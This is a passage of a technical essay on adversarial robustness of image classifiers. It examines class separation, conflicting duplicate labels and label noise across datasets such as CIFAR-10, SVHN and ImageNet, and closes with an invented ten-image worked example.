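| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

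With the original labels, all four datasets have the separation of at least 2r that robust memorisation requires. SVHN comes closest to failing, with a separation of 0.094 where 2r is 0.062. The radius for Restricted ImageNet is very small, but its separation is also large enough for a radius of 0.031.

The SVHN figure depends on leaving out three images: both copies of the duplicated photograph, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and an image that is clearly mislabelled. For Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out eight images, about 0.003% of the training set. Six were copies of three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and the other two were very noisy. Leaving out the eight raised the separation from zero to 0.180.

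To check that real networks can exploit this separation between classes, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. Under adversarial attack at the usual radii, these networks correctly classified 99.98% of the test images in MNIST, 99.90% in SVHN and 99.99% in CIFAR-10. These accuracies don't measure generalization, because the networks had trained on the test images, but they confirm that standard architectures can fit these finite datasets robustly.

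With random labels, most pairs of images get different labels, so the last column is close to the distance between the two nearest images regardless of label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it still exceeds 2r. A dataset can therefore pass the test even when its labels carry no information, so passing doesn't show that the labels are right. MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass mainly because hardly any two of their images lie within 2r of each other, as the success of TRADES with random labels had already suggested for CIFAR-10. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet fail with random labels because they contain identical or nearly identical images, which normally share a label.

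Yang and colleagues conclude that images of one class lie closer together than images of different classes. The smallest distances support this, but the averages on CIFAR-10 barely do. The mean distance to the nearest differently labelled image is 0.479 with the original labels and 0.476 with random ones.

These averages agree with the plots on which Paleka and Sanyal base their doubt about single-class balls. The plots show similar distances within and between CIFAR-10 classes in both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞. CIFAR-10 is separated because its images are spread sparsely through pixel space, not because its classes form tight clusters there.

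Two images that differ only by 0.212 in a single colour value are 0.212 apart in both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂, so an ℓ∞ audit does not show whether images are well separated in ℓ₂. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, provide an indirect check. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes, and calculated how often the nearest-neighbour rule withstands any ℓ₂ change of up to 1.74. On training images it always did. These images must therefore be more than 1.74 from any differently labelled training image, since moving to a closer one would have been a successful attack. That distance is well above the ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 used in a common CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark.

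### Copies with different labels

Garg and colleagues found many conflicts in CIFAR-100, which was not among the four datasets. They ranked training images by input curvature and inspected the top of the list. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to duplicate pairs with different labels. In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. These counts amount to 0.07% of CIFAR-100's training images and 0.004% of ImageNet's, but they are minimums because they exclude any conflicting pairs further down the ranking.

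Garg and colleagues also looked at the most suspicious images from earlier searches for duplicates and for label errors, but these did not clearly reveal the conflicts. This is probably because finding a conflict requires comparing both the images and their labels, while a duplicate search can ignore labels and a label-error search usually judges one image at a time.

The network reportedly memorised the conflicting duplicates, so at least the pairs it fitted completely must differ slightly. A count of duplicates does not give δ, which is needed to say how close the boundary is.

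The way ImageNet was built makes such conflicts more likely. Kisel and colleagues report an earlier finding that its makers removed duplicates only within each class, which leaves copies with conflicting labels in place. Many classes also overlap in meaning. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, on the training images labelled "laptop", it assigned 44.6% of them to "notebook". Of the "tiger cat" images, it assigned 57.2% to "tabby" and 23.8% to "tiger". Some of these predictions are the model's own mistakes, but the dictionary definitions of laptop and notebook also overlap, so two copies of one photograph could have conflicting labels without either label being wrong.

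Audits in 2026 found the same problem in more specialised collections. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, first screened 7,216 brain scans in four classes using perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking images. Brain scans share so much anatomy and dark background that hashes also match different images, so Asare then compared the candidate pairs pixel by pixel. This left 288 groups of pixel-identical images (626 images in all) and ten verified pairs with different class labels.

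*Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports 23 clusters of duplicates with conflicting labels in AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs in 20 categories. Five conflicting pairs have one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. If a network fits the training copy's label and is robust enough to give the test copy the same label, it gets the test copy wrong according to its recorded label.

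*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) identifies 19 programs labeled both malware and benign in MaleX, a collection of computer programs converted to images. Five malware families also appear as two classes each, under names that differ only in a suffix. If one program always produces the same image, the 19 conflicts have δ = 0 and no classifier can fit both labels.

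| Dataset | How the researchers searched | Conflicts found |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ distance, whole training set | 1 pair |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ distance, whole training set | 3 pairs |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 images with the highest input curvature | 36 images |
| ImageNet | 100 images with the highest input curvature | 45 images |
| Brain scans | Hashes, then pixels | 10 pairs |
| AQUA20 | Search for duplicates and near-duplicates | 23 clusters |
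| MaleX | Check for programs with two labels | 19 programs |

The searches differ too much to support a ranking of the datasets. In the first five rows, where the size of the collection is known, the conflicts found affect less than 0.3% of the images. Conflicts this rare can hardly raise a network's overall adversarial risk unless their effect extends far beyond δ.

Large clusters of copies are a possible exception. In Malimg, another malware collection, one class consists of 142 images that form a single near-duplicate cluster. If each label were wrong independently with probability 5%, the cluster would have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one wrong label. With even one wrong label, an interpolating network would make an error within the cluster's diameter of every image in the cluster. Real labelling errors are probably not independent, since copies often receive their label together.

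### Wrong labels without a close neighbour

Mislabelled images are much more common than conflicting duplicates, though estimates vary widely. Sanyal and colleagues call label noise "not at all uncommon" in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but give no count. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, which has several people's labels for each image. It takes one person's label at random for each image, and 5.2% of the labels it audits are wrong. This is the error rate of single annotators, not of the labels that come with CIFAR-10.

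Estimates of how many of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have label problems differ by a factor of about ten. *SelfClean*, an automatic method described in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), estimates 262 label errors, or 0.5%. Kisel and colleagues compared several studies in which people had rechecked the labels. Only a third of the images had a label that every study reviewing them agreed on. Even among those images, about 6% had a wrong original label, showed several labelled objects or were ambiguous. The 6% figure covers more kinds of problem, and SelfClean probably flags only the most obvious errors.

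Separate counts of duplicates and label errors do not show how often the two coincide. In Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,574 photographs of skin conditions, the automatic method estimates 2,446 near-duplicates and 103 label errors. If errors were as common among near-duplicates as elsewhere, about 15 of the 2,446 would be mislabelled. The true number could be much higher or lower, depending on whether the copies were labelled separately.

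A wrong label forces a short adversarial distance only if the image has a close neighbour with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the nearest differently labelled image is about 0.48 away on average, even with random labels. For a typical wrong label, the two-point bound therefore only guarantees a boundary within about 0.24 of one of the two images, nearly eight times the usual attack radius. Yet in experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, random labels on CIFAR-10 raised adversarial error at radii of 0.004 and below. Close conflicting pairs cannot be the main cause, which again points to the wide misclassified regions that Paleka and Sanyal propose.

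Many human labelling errors also name a class close to the true one. In CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 that people relabelled, 35% of the wrong labels are in the same broader group as the true class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* also compares each recorded label with the closest other class according to a trained network. That class is often a usable correction. It is the true class for 77–93% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N, the corresponding version of CIFAR-10, but for only 39–65% of those in CIFAR-100N.

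### How a copy can be far away

An ℓ∞ audit will miss most conflicts between copies of an image that differ by cropping, shifting or heavy compression, because these edits can change individual pixel values by a large amount. For example, if a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel can turn a column of 32 pixels from white to black, which changes 96 colour values by the full range. The shifted copy is then at a distance of 1 from the original in ℓ∞ and 9.8 in ℓ₂. That ℓ∞ distance is larger than the distance between a typical CIFAR-10 image and its nearest neighbour in another class. Photographs have softer edges, but these edits affect them in the same way.

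Some audits look for near-duplicates by comparing the features that a trained network computes from each image. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, counts two pictures as near-duplicates if one is a transformation of the other or if they show the same skin lesion, possibly from different viewpoints. It searched for candidates among nearest neighbours in the features of networks trained without labels. Two views of one lesion may have few matching pixels, so the number of near-duplicates depends heavily on the definition.

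Fitting conflicting labels on two copies of an image rules out a guarantee that the transformation connecting them leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, a network that ignores one-pixel shifts must give an image and its shifted copy the same label. If the copies are far apart in ℓ∞ distance, fitting both labels does not contradict an ℓ∞ guarantee with a small radius, but it might still weaken robustness indirectly. When the features of the two copies are close, the last layer has to be steep to separate them. A small change to the pixels might then change the prediction, depending on how easily pixel changes move the features in the relevant direction.

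Data augmentation can turn a distant conflict into an exact one. Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on randomly cropped and mirrored images, as is common, but a separation measured on the stored images does not account for these changes. If a dataset contains a photograph and its mirror image under different labels, random mirroring gives the network the same pixels under both labels, so the conflict has δ = 0.

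Sample size also matters, because the same distribution can look separated in a small dataset and not in a large one. Suppose two random images have a one in ten billion chance of having different labels and lying within 2r of each other. A set of 50,000 images contains 1.25 billion pairs, so the expected number of close conflicts is 0.125, and there is an 88% chance of finding none. A set the size of ImageNet contains about 800 billion pairs, so the expected number is about 80.

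### A check on ten photographs

In this invented example, ten photographs are each labeled "cat" or "dog", and the attack radius is r = 0.031 in ℓ∞, so 2r = 0.062. Photograph B is a recompressed copy of A, and D is a shifted copy of C. The feature distances come from a separate pretrained network rather than the network under test, because fitting conflicting labels can push the two copies' features apart and hide the conflict.

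| Image | Label | Network's prediction | Nearest image with the other label, pixels | Nearest image with the other label, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | B, 0.02 | B, 0.01 |
| B | dog | dog | A, 0.02 | A, 0.01 |
| C | cat | cat | F, 0.31 | D, 0.03 |
| D | dog | cat | E, 0.28 | C, 0.03 |
| E | cat | cat | D, 0.28 | H, 0.62 |
| F | dog | dog | C, 0.31 | G, 0.55 |
| G | cat | cat | H, 0.35 | F, 0.55 |
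| H | dog | dog | G, 0.35 | E, 0.62 |
| I | cat | cat | J, 0.40 | J, 0.70 |
| J | dog | dog | I, 0.40 | I, 0.70 |

The smallest pixel distance is 0.02, so no network can keep all ten recorded labels constant within a radius of 0.031. The largest radius that could work for all ten is just under 0.01. If the smallest distance had been above 0.062, some network would be robust at every training image, but the trained network might not be.

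The lower quartile is 0.28 and the median is 0.31, so the closest pair is unusually close. For the eight images other than A and B, a classifier can keep the recorded label constant within any radius below 0.14. A guarantee can use this larger radius if its stated coverage is 80% of the images.

Two of the ten images, A and B, have different labels and lie within 2r = 0.062 of each other. Only one of them has to fail, since a network that predicts "cat" for both can be robust at A and wrong only at B. The best possible training accuracy under attack is therefore 90%. In a larger dataset, the number of unavoidable failures is the smallest number of images that must be removed so that no two images with different labels remain within 2r of each other. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm can find a smallest set of images to remove.

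Yang and colleagues mention adversarial pruning, an earlier method that removes training images until the classes are separated in this way. They also cite two studies that used optimal transport to calculate the lowest error any classifier could have under attack, and found it to be zero on standard datasets at typical radii.

Removing images changes what a guarantee covers, so the guarantee has to account for the removed images. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues suggest a simple way to do this in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020). They proved that adversarial training succeeds when all training inputs are far enough apart, and checked this assumption by measuring ℓ₂ distances from 500 random CIFAR-10 images to their nearest neighbours. Probably only a very small fraction were too close. Zhang and colleagues note that one can exclude these images and add their share to the final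 error under attack. In the example, a network that is robust at every image except B would have an error of 10%, not zero.

**Feature distance.** The attack radius does not apply to feature distances, so they need their own threshold. One way to set it is to crop, shift and recompress each image slightly and measure how far its features move. If 95% of these changes move the features by less than 0.05, pairs whose features are closer than 0.05 deserve inspection. Here that adds C and D, which are 0.70 apart in pixels. This is too far apart to limit the ℓ∞ guarantee, but no guarantee against small shifts can cover both of their recorded labels.

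The network has fitted both A and B, so each is 0.02 from an input that the network assigns to the other class, and both fail at radius 0.031. The network has not fitted D, so it need not have a boundary between C and D, but D counts as an error. Under the recorded labels, the network can therefore be both robust and correct on at most seven of the ten images. An attack or a certificate would still have to test those seven.

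Someone should also look at the photographs to see which label is correct. If C and D show a cat, D's label is wrong and the network is right about both. If they show a dog, the network is wrong about both, and a certificate would only prove that it makes the same mistake on nearby inputs. Because the network does not fit D's label, it does not interpolate the training data, so theorems about interpolating networks do not apply to it.

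Running the same search between test and training images estimates how often new images fall close to a training image with a different label. If none of N random test images lies within 2r of a differently labelled training image, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of new images from the same source do. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this limit is 0.03%. The estimate applies only to this training set, so a larger one from the same source would need a new check.
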